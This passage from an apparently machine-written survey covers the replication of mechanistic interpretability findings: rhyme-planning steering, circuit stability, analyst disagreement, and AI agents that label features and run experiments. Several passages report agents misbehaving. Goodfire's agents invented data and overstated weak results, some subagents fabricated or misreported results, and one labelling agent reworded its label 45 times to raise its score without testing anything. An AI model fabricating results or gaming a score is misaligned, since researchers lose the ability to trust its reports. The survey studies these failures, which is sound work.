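| Gemma 2 2B | 426,000 features | -out | 0.00000005 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 524,000 features | -ee | 0.000001 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000003 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.00000003 | 0.0000045 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -teen | 0.0000001 | 0.0000018 |
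| Qwen3-0.6B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000003 | 0.0000015 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20,000 per layer | -ation | 0.0000002 | 0.0000008 |

The position claim held in all seven pairs, although only the first two effects were large enough to change what the model would write. But the effect peaked at the last token of the prompt in six pairs and at the token before that in the seventh, never at the expected newline. Random features usually had their strongest effect at the last token too, though it was much smaller. The location of the peak therefore has little to do with rhyme, since steering right before a word is the most direct way to influence it.

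A model that has to fill in only one missing word of a poem has nothing to plan, so Jacopin also stopped the poem at the newline before its fourth line, steered the model there, and let it write the whole line. When the added word was "around", Gemma began 703 of 720 lines with it and then carried on as before. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which kept the poem's own "-out" rhyme.

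The planned measure, the number of lines ending in the new rhyme, rose from 21 to 38 with steering. But it included lines that both began and ended with "around". When Jacopin excluded lines in which the added word appeared before the end, the count fell from 20 without steering to 4 with it. Jacopin did this recount after the results were in, but the other three pairs showed almost no redirected rhymes by any measure. The experiment was large enough to detect a change in about 6% of lines in the least sensitive pair, far below the 70% that Lindsey and colleagues reported.

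To test the plan claim, Jacopin classified every active feature at the newlines and found that rhyme features were no more common there than in the middle of a line. This search could miss a plan stored in some other form, so the last experiment used activation patching, which does not rely on features. Jacopin took two poems that differed only in the last word of the third line and copied the newline's complete activations from one to the other at every layer. Gemma 2 2B switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines with the patch and 4 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other models either did not rhyme reliably enough for this experiment or were not tested.

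The patch didn't change the last word of the third line, and steering at that word changed the rhyme in all the models Maar and colleagues tested. A small model can retrieve the sound from that word when it generates the rhyme, as in the circuit that Hanna and Ameisen describe. So the patching result is evidence against a plan stored at the newline, but it doesn't show that the model has no information about the rhyme until the end.

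Jacopin calls the outcome a boundary condition, meaning that the site and plan claims do not extend to these models with these tools. Jacopin estimates that the models are a hundred to a thousand times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and planning may appear only in larger models. An earlier version of the paper concluded that the small models improvise. Reviewers objected that failing to find a plan does not show that there isn't one. They were right, because improvisation is the simplest explanation for the missing evidence but not the only possible one.

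The Gemma 2 results suggest that the effect might depend on model size. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had a pronounced effect in the 9-billion-parameter model, while Jacopin found nothing there in the 2-billion-parameter one. But Qwen3 32B is larger than either and showed no pronounced effect, so size can't be the only factor. The steering vectors used by Maar and colleagues also represent a rhyming sound rather than a particular word, which makes even their positive result weaker than Anthropic's.

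### Settings that outsiders have to guess

All three studies test generalisation. A strict replication would need Claude 3.5 Haiku's activations and a transcoder trained on them, and Anthropic has released neither. Maar and colleagues add that training a cross-layer transcoder even for a modest open model takes days on an expensive graphics card.

The published description also leaves some choices to whoever repeats the test. According to Jacopin, it gives no steering strength and no probabilities without steering. Jacopin's own best strength ranged from 1 to 25 across the pairs. In the Qwen3 pair with 16,000 features per layer, replacing one added feature with another raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability. The result also depended on the transcoder. For the same model and rhyme, the best probability was 0.009 with one transcoder and 0.0000015 with another. A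 test may therefore fail because of an unlucky setting or succeed because the tester tried many.

Methods without a transcoder have a similar problem. When Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' procedure on three of their models, the steering vector had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The same multiplier of 1.5 therefore adds a much larger vector in Gemma than in Llama.

Open materials at least let people find mistakes. Jacopin's earlier work had reported rhyme features active at the last token of the prompt, but the code was reading the model's activations at the wrong point. Once the code was corrected, the same features had an activation of exactly zero. The steering results had not exposed the error because they don't depend on that reading. Jacopin found the error by checking whether the transcoder could reproduce the layer's output.

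Anthropic could settle part of the question without releasing the model. It could publish the steering strengths and the result for each poem, and run Jacopin's patching experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, since that experiment doesn't require a transcoder or a choice of steering strength.

### Tools tested on known answers

Researchers can also test circuit tracing on a task whose mechanism is already partly known. Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. It trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and drew the attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work on this task had found neurons that promote years later than the one in the prompt and suppress earlier ones.

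The graph did contain features for large numbers and late dates, so the method found relevant parts without the hand-designed experiments of the original study. But those parts formed a less coherent mechanism. The most influential feature for the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only when the starting year was 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, and was also active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire chose its features from a single prompt, which may have included irrelevant ones. The known circuit is also an imperfect standard for comparison, because Shi and colleagues found that many of its connections are unnecessary.

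A re-test of weight-sparse models gave clearer grounds for caution about circuits found by pruning. In 2025 Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, and reported that pruning these models yields small, readable circuits. A researcher who rebuilt the method found smaller circuits than in an ordinary model on two of three tasks, with a weaker advantage on the third. The researcher then applied the same pruning to a nonsense task, in which the model should write "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

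A method that looks for any subset of the network that performs a task can evidently find one the model never uses. On a simplified IOI task, many pruning runs gave circuits that failed completely when both people had the same gender, although the whole model was right 81% of the time. The circuit size measurement largely held up, but small size was poor evidence of faithfulness. The re-test may have made the problem worse by mostly setting removed activations to zero, where Gao and colleagues had used averages.

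### How often two analysts would disagree

The weight-sparse runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data, but analysts differ in many more ways. In August 2026, Mahale measured how often analysts' choices would lead to different conclusions about GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit is poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have reported a different one.

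Mahale combined options for seven choices: how to score connections, what to replace ablated activations with, how to corrupt the sentence, and which metric, cutoff, prompt wording and random seed to use. Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the cutoff. For the other 7,561, a fixed program turned the circuit into a short claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether its size makes it sparse, moderate or distributed.

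The flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random give different claims:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give claim c. Suppose ten analysts examine one model, and five conclude "early", three "late" and two "middle". There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to pick one analyst and then another. The two agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

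The flip rate for the real circuits was 73.2%. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next most common, "late layers, sparse", came from 28.5%. These claims contradict each other about where in the model the computation happens. No single choice was responsible for the flips, since the rate was still 59.4% when the metric, the most influential choice, was held fixed.

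Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The flip rate falls to 57.3% when the claim covers only the layers, and to 27.1% when the circuits being compared also have the same number of connections. Random circuits matched in the same way disagree 38.2% of the time, so the search does find something about the model.

The 27.1% is an average over very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections all led to the same claim, probably because they involve nearly every component. At each smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%. An analyst who wants a circuit small enough to read should therefore expect a higher flip rate than the average.

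Some of Mahale's specifications, however, are hard to defend as finished analyses. About a third of the claims came from circuits with only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, roughly the same as guessing between two names. A careful analyst would probably have noticed and changed the settings. The 73.2% figure describes the options the software offers, and people who check their circuits would presumably disagree less often. They would still disagree, though, since the flip rate at 2,000 connections was 57%.

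### Different circuits, one computation

Makou and colleagues also found different copying circuits with common and rare words, but the circuits shared one mechanism. Even repeated searches with words of similar frequency returned different but interchangeable circuits. Makou and colleagues suggest that the search picks one circuit from many equivalent ones. A smaller repeat of the experiment on subject-verb agreement gave the same pattern.

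If that were true of IOI, Mahale's analysts would be describing different parts of one mechanism, and "early" and "late" could both be right. Mahale tested this by recording which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of the sentences, but their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was only 0.015. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

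Both findings can hold because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed the words but kept the search method, the ablation and, within each model, a cutoff chosen so that the circuit still performed the task. Mahale changed the method. Miller and colleagues had already shown that the kind of ablation partly determines what an experiment tests, so circuits found with different ablations may each be correct for a different question. Many of Mahale's circuits also perform poorly, and two circuits whose answers are mostly chance will not succeed on the same sentences.

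The two studies also differ in how they test whether circuits are the same. Kappa measures whether circuits make the same mistakes, but two accurate circuits could share a mechanism and still fail on different sentences because each lacks a different minor part. Makou and colleagues tested the computation more directly, by trying the connections from one circuit on the other's inputs and swapping internal activations between conditions. Applying those tests to the more accurate of Mahale's circuits would show how far the two studies conflict. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, one of the models Makou and colleagues used, but the repeat will vary the analysis in the same way as before.

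Until then, a replication that finds different heads or connections should not count as a refutation by itself. Researchers who claim to have found a circuit have to specify whether they mean the particular connections or the computation those connections carry out.

### Why the search is unstable

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, traced the instability to the way researchers estimate circuits from samples of sentences. Patching gives the exact effect of a connection for one sentence and one corrupted version of it. But a circuit is supposed to describe a whole class of sentences, so researchers average the effects over a sample and keep the connections that score above a cutoff.

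Suppose, with invented numbers, that a connection has effects of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 on four sentences, and that the cutoff is 0.25. The average is 0.3, so the connection is included in the circuit. If a new sample omits the sentence with the large effect and includes the last one twice, the average falls to 0.15 and the connection is excluded, even though the model hasn't changed. With thousands of connections near the cutoff, small changes in the sample can produce a very different circuit.

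Méloux and colleagues measured this by drawing 100 new samples from each dataset and repeating the whole search, using three tasks and three models. They also varied the wording, the corruption and the search settings. Even when computed exactly, the effects differed widely between sentences, and the fast approximations that most researchers use added more noise. Almost every source of variation led to unstable circuits. The researchers recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the circuit changes.

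Resampling can't solve non-identifiability, a deeper problem in which several incompatible explanations fit all the evidence equally well. Suppose two heads, A and B, each carry the same signal, and the model needs only one of them. A circuit containing only A and a circuit containing only B would both reproduce the behaviour. They are equally small and faithful, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one or testing more sentences. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions for cases like this, such as giving A and B conflicting signals to see how the model combines them. If the explanations still fit equally well, it advises researchers to report all of them.

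### The dead salmon

The salmon in that paper's title comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead fish in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond. With so many regions to test, some will match the photographs by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration on BERT with random parameters. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many components of the activations appeared to correlate with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The usual correction removes the correlations, but the probe's result is harder to dismiss. The fair comparison for a trained network is therefore a network with random parameters, as in Hewitt and Liang's untrained baseline, rather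 than chance.

Researchers can make that comparison before they publish, without waiting for another team. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic test, because if the real result beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, just under the usual limit of 0.05. Researchers can also resample and try other defensible settings, as Mahale did on one model in a single study.

But a baseline rules out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test, so a result can pass one and still mean less than it seems. When Jacopin gave Gemma random parameters, the large steering effect disappeared, so that effect depends on what the model learned. The control with random features in the trained model was still needed to show that the position of the effect had little to do with rhyme.

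Internal checks also share the original study's code, model and blind spots. If a program reads activations at the wrong point, it will do so in the random network as well. A baseline run on Claude 3.5 Haiku can't show whether a small open model plans its rhymes, or vice versa. Those questions need outside tests and other models. Non-identifiability, though, limits replication as much as it limits internal checks. If a search method favours head A, a second team using the same method will find A again, and their agreement will provide no evidence about head B.

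## 2023 to 2026: AI systems label features and run interpretability experiments

In most of the cases so far, people chose the experiments and wrote the explanations. But a single SAE can have hundreds of thousands of features, far more than a team could label by hand, so since 2023 researchers have used language models, first to label features and then to run experiments. The hard part now is grading the explanations. Researchers usually have another language model score them or compare them with published findings, and either method can give a wrong explanation a high mark.

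### GPT-4 explains the neurons of GPT-2

In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored the explanations by simulation:

1. GPT-4 reads passages in which the neuron is very active and writes a short explanation, such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 reads passages alongside the explanation, without the real activations, and guesses how active the neuron is at each token.
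3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations.

A more direct test would be to intervene on the neuron and check whether the explanation captures the neuron's effect on the model. That takes a lot of compute, and according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation because they had found it a reasonable substitute.

In its summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 but acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. It also warned that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation and could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text.

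Four months later, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8. The researchers wrote sentences containing things each explanation covered, and searched a large body of text for other words that activated the neuron. The neurons responded to 64% of the things their explanations covered (precision), and the explanations covered 50% of what the neurons responded to (recall). A neuron labelled "four-digit years", for example, was active on "1959" in one sentence but not on "2003" in another. Explanations paired with random neurons scored zero on a measure combining precision and recall, so GPT-4's labels did carry information. Among these 300, higher simulation scores did not go with better results (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and so narrow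 a range could hide a relationship.

Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 labels it "the years 2000 and 2001". The score comes from ten passages, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the mistake can show up only if at least one of the random five contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes the same weakness as a bias towards recall. For a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", simulation tends to favour the overly broad label "the word 'stop'".

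The second test was causal. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues ran this test for numbers, verbs, times and places, using the neurons whose labels GPT-4 was most confident about. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons picked by a simple correlation with the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the interventions were able to detect one. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task.

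Bills and colleagues claimed only that their explanations predicted activations, so the causal result limits how others can use the labels more than it contradicts the paper. The first test does narrow the original claim, because it covers the neurons that were supposed to be well explained.

### Fifty labels checked by hand

Researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features and from simulation to simpler tests. Delphi, a widely used library from EleutherAI, has a language model label a feature from examples and then scores the label in two ways. In detection, a model reads the label and predicts which sentences activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens in a sentence are the ones that activate the feature.

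Parkhamchuk and Payne, working in the autumn 2025 cohort of the research programme SPAR, checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the labels. They judged 19 of the 50, or 38%, to have failed:

| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A list of specific tokens that misses the general pattern |
| Describes the input when the feature concerns the output | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
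| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words where 14 would do |

The 38% figure depends on a demanding standard. A label had to be correct, cover both weak and strong activations, mention any clear effect on the output, and fit in one or two sentences. Only two labels were plainly false. With 50 features from one layer, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.

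Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent, also on Claude Haiku 4.5, that could test its hypotheses and steer the model. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a third score, compared with 83.8% for Delphi. Human interpretability researchers with similar tools averaged 67.6% and wrote the best label for only one feature. For a feature that responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", the human label included all three phrases and scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label included only "so far" and scored 97.5%.

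One explanation is that the humans described the whole range of a feature's activity, over 98% of which lies below the strongest activations, and that Claude Haiku 4.5 had trouble applying their longer descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne favour this view, but they also set the criteria by which the human labels were better. Their strongest evidence comes from systems that optimised the score. In one run the agent reworded its label 45 times for a gain of 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used the steering tool, which could have revealed features that concern the output, because steering results didn't raise its score. A short script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several styles of label and keeping the highest-scoring one.

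Even an accurate label may describe a feature that says little about the model, since SAEs trained on random networks also produce readable features.

### Agents that run their own experiments

Goodfire gave its research agent, Scribe, a much more open task. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* describes how the company gave Scribe an SAE for Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, along with the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. Scribe picked out one that is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA. Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in their paper on Evo 2. The account doesn't name the language model Scribe used in this run, so it is hard to know whether that model's training data could have included the paper.

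Goodfire found its agents too optimistic. Some invented data when a bug stopped them from getting real results, described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", or accepted 100% accuracy that came from an error in their own code. A second model can catch some of these problems, and in one case GPT-5 spotted a mistake in an experiment written by Claude Sonnet 4. People still have to check the results, which Goodfire calls the main bottleneck. It also suggests running several agents on one question and treating agreement between them as replication. But agents built on the same model share its knowledge and tendencies, so their agreement is closer to a robustness check.

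*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes InterpAgent, a system that looks for features and refines their labels. For each label, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, scores the label on seven measures, and revises it up to four times. In one case, the original label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, while the revised labels correctly described the text as informal French.

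The overall figures are less convincing than this example. A revised label scored highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was compared with four revised ones, so if all five were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revised label would score highest 80% of the time. The original scored highest 37% of the time with GPT-4o mini, nearly twice the 20% expected under those assumptions. The 80% benchmark is too high because the revised labels often resembled one another, but comparing the original with only the final revision would have avoided the problem.

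InterpAgent also searched the neurons of a weight-sparse model and recovered some that Gao and colleagues had identified by hand. This is better evidence of discovery than Scribe's result, because Gao and colleagues published in November 2025, after the release of all three language models named in the study. The search also compares activations statistically, so what a language model remembers from training can't influence it much.

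### Finding one feature among 131,072

The newest models in any of these studies appear in a benchmark from September 2026. Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave ten agents a concept, such as Portuguese or cats, and asked for the feature that best represents it in an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B. The agents wrote their own test sentences, saw which features responded, and submitted one. Tan and colleagues compared it with a reference feature selected by experts, on three scores:

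- Rank: how strongly the feature responds to the concept relative to the rest of the dictionary, where 100 matches the expert feature.
- Selectivity: 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1), where AUROC measures how well the feature separates texts that express the concept from similar texts that don't.
- Steering: how much adding the feature makes the model's output express the concept, beyond both the unmodified model and a random direction. GPT-4o rates the output from 0 to 4, and Tan and colleagues rescale the gain to 100.

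| Agent's model | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert feature | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 | 85.56 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 | 65.82 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 | 65.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 | 65.04 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 | 62.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 | 57.28 |

The agents came close to the experts at telling concepts apart, but their steering scores were barely half as good. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in finding features with a causal effect. The set-up exaggerates this gap. During the search, the agents could measure activations but couldn't steer, so they couldn't test how well a feature steered, which determined a third of their grade. At least some of the expert features also came from public steering presets, which people presumably chose because they steer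 well.

The average also favours features that resemble the expert's. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol found a feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the expert feature (88.8 against 85.0). The feature scored only 64.2 overall because its weak activations gave it a rank score of 4.

Some failures came from the agents themselves, which could design a good control but didn't always interpret the result correctly. Claude Opus 5 wrote a sensible test for a Portuguese feature, using the same sentence in three languages, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms, chose one with an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that contained no symptoms, and dismissed that activation as negligible. But when Claude Opus 5 looked for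 a cat feature, it noticed that a promising candidate also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic", and rejected it.

Stronger models have come out since, but these studies include no comparable test of them. The newer models may well do better, because agents built on more generally capable models tended to score higher on the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.80).

### Grading an agent against published circuits

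The benchmark's answer key is a set of features that experts picked. For explanations of circuits, the nearest equivalent is what human researchers have published, and Haklay and colleagues examined what happens when that is the standard. They collected six circuit analyses:

| Task | Model | Components to explain |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18 heads |
| IOI | Pythia-160M | 14 heads |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers |
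| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads |
| Entity tracking (which object is in which box) | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads |

The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components and had to work out what each one does. It could inspect attention patterns, patch activations, and convert a component's output into the words it promotes. Claude then grouped the components by function. GPT-5 matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. An explanation counted as correct if GPT-5 chose the description the original researchers had given that component.

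For comparison, in a one-shot system, Claude received the results of a fixed set of experiments and wrote an explanation in a single pass. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, an average of 14.2 per component, and wrote new sentences to test its ideas, for example by replacing the two people with a company and its client. But it matched the published explanations only about as often as the one-shot system did. Both were competitive with the human analyses, but neither reproduced them consistently.

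The additional experiments may have added nothing. Or the grading may have missed what they added, because scoring answers by whether they match a published description gives no credit for checking whether that description holds for other sentences.

Some of the disagreements pointed to problems in the published work. Tigges and colleagues had labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then tested the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, where it attended most to the previous token in 42% of cases. The label came from a study of IOI sentences, so this result limits how widely the label applies but doesn't show that it was wrong for those sentences. Still, the agent had lost marks for a doubt that turned out to be reasonable.

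The entity tracking circuit had a similar problem. According to the published account, a large group of heads fetches the object in a given box. Both systems found several heads in the group whose behaviour didn't consistently fit that role. Four of the researchers behind *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, including Haklay, had also worked on the original account whose labels they were now questioning.

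### When the agent already knows the answer

Agreement with a published result may come from the model's memory of it. Claude Opus 4.1 could recite the IOI circuit from memory. It didn't mention recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, although the one-shot system once described head 9.9 as a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly, but an imperfect match doesn't rule out memory.

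For the entity tracking task, Claude didn't acknowledge knowing the published result but could still guess a similar algorithm. Researchers have explained only a few simple behaviours in this much detail, and there are few plausible ways to perform them, so an agent can reach the published answer by guessing well.

The agent didn't rely on memory alone, as the test with scrambled results showed. For that test, Haklay and colleagues mixed real and scrambled results in varying proportions:

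shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result

The agent receives the real data when α is 0 and only scrambled data when α is 1. Both the agent and the one-shot system became less accurate once α went above 0.7.

Below that level, accuracy hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. Claude may have filled the gaps from memory, or the real pattern may still have been visible. In an invented example, a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention and two other words 0.1 each, and the values are shuffled differently for every sentence. Over many sentences, the shuffled values average 0.33 for each word. At α = 0.7, "Mary" then averages 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.33, or about 0.47, and the other words average about 0.26 each. An agent that looked at enough sentences could still pick out the right word. Repeating the test on a circuit that Claude couldn't recall would help separate the two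 explanations.

An agent's agreement with a famous paper adds little support to the paper's claim if the agent remembers the paper. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent agrees with a published explanation 90% of the time when the explanation is right. If it works only from the data, it might agree with a wrong explanation 20% of the time, so agreement would raise our confidence from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. If it remembers the paper and agrees with a wrong explanation 85% of the time, agreement raises our confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.85), or 51%. Disagreement can be informative even when the agent has read the paper, because the evidence must have outweighed what the agent remembered. It still needs checking, since the agent may have made a mistake.

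### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their parameters should hardly affect the model. One part of a head determines where it attends, and another determines what information it passes on. The researchers swapped each part separately between every pair of heads, measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed on 40 examples, and averaged the two results to get a distance between the heads.

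They then used these distances to score the groups with a standard measure called the silhouette. For each head it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other heads in its group and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.3 from the next scores (0.3 − 0.1)/0.3, or 0.67. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average scores.

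| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems scored above chance, and the published groups scored higher than both on every task except coloured objects, where all three were about equal. Memory can't inflate these scores the way it inflates agreement with a paper, because the swaps test whether a grouping fits the model even if Claude recalls it.

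Even the published groups never scored above 0.21 on a scale that goes up to 1. Either the heads within a group differ more than their shared name implies, or the swap is a crude test. Heads in different layers receive different inputs, for instance, so a swap could disrupt the model even if both heads do the same job. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to match the published ones better, but for IOI in Pythia-160M the correlation was only 0.03. The measure also doesn't test the descriptions, so a group of name movers would score the same if the agent had labelled them all "previous token" heads. Haklay and colleagues offer the measure as a proof of concept.

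### Questions with no published answer

Another way to rule out memory is to ask a question whose answer isn't public. In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had people who wrote those papers review the results (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. One question, close to interpretability, was whether a language model's personas can be broken down into traits and controlled through its parameters. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

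The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure to five weaknesses:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable result requires, and relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets.
- They answered criticism by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments.
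- They didn't abandon an approach that was failing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
- They left more than half of their model budget unspent.
- They gradually lost track of instructions, including the page limit.

The agent working on tabular data tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. A false negative of this kind could do lasting harm in interpretability, because people have little reason to retest an idea that supposedly doesn't work.

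These agents didn't show the optimism that Goodfire had described. They dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case.

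Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers had also already answered the questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the core team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the weaknesses. That agent used up its budget early and found more realistic data, but its paper still made no new contribution.

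### Very few findings have been checked by outsiders

None of these studies reports an independent replication of a new finding made by an agent. In the clearest successes, Scribe's ribosomal RNA feature and the neurons InterpAgent recovered, agents rediscovered what people had already found. Goodfire mentions one result that seems new, a direction in an image model's parameters that can be used to reduce memorisation, but it came from a test run and Goodfire reports no outside check. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that InterpAgent found a feature in Gemma 2 2B and that suppressing it weakened the model's refusal of a dangerous request. They withheld the feature's identity for safety reasons, so nobody else can repeat that exact experiment.

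AI-written labels have had more scrutiny, but only a few hundred have been checked, by Huang and colleagues and by Parkhamchuk and Payne. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons, about 0.1% of those GPT-4 explained.

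## 2025 and 2026: AI agents take over the rerunning

Checking an interpretability study by hand takes hours, and agents can now produce dozens of them. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing and trusting their work. Tan thought the reviewing could be automated too, because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and anyone with the model can test a causal claim by intervening on the model. In February 2026 Bai, Tan and colleagues published *The Story is Not the Science*, which introduced MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews such studies.

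### How MechEvalAgent checks a study

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It starts with the study's plan, code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and the final report. Human researchers rarely publish a plan, so for their work Bai and colleagues took the goal, claims and method from the paper. Separate agents then make three checks, each with a list of pass-or-fail items:

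1. Coherence. An agent compares the report with the recorded results, and the plan with the code. It also checks whether the effects are large enough to matter, whether the choices have a stated reason, and whether the report gives any measure of uncertainty.
2. Reproducibility. An agent runs the code block by block, looking for errors and wrong formulas. A fresh session of the same model then repeats the experiment from the plan, code and walkthrough, and writes its own account. Another agent compares this with the original report. The numbers must agree to within 5%, and the conclusions must match.
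3. Generalisability. An agent tries the finding on a new model and on new data, and tries any new method on a similar task. It has up to three attempts, and one successful example is enough.

The replicating agent never sees the report, so it can't copy the conclusions or work backwards from the numbers. In one study of how a model completes acronyms, the original agent reported a correlation of 0.66 as its circuit's score. The replication gave 0.72, about 9% higher, in all three runs. The original agent had used only the first 20 examples without mentioning it, and the human judge had missed this. The replicating agent followed the plan and used all the examples.

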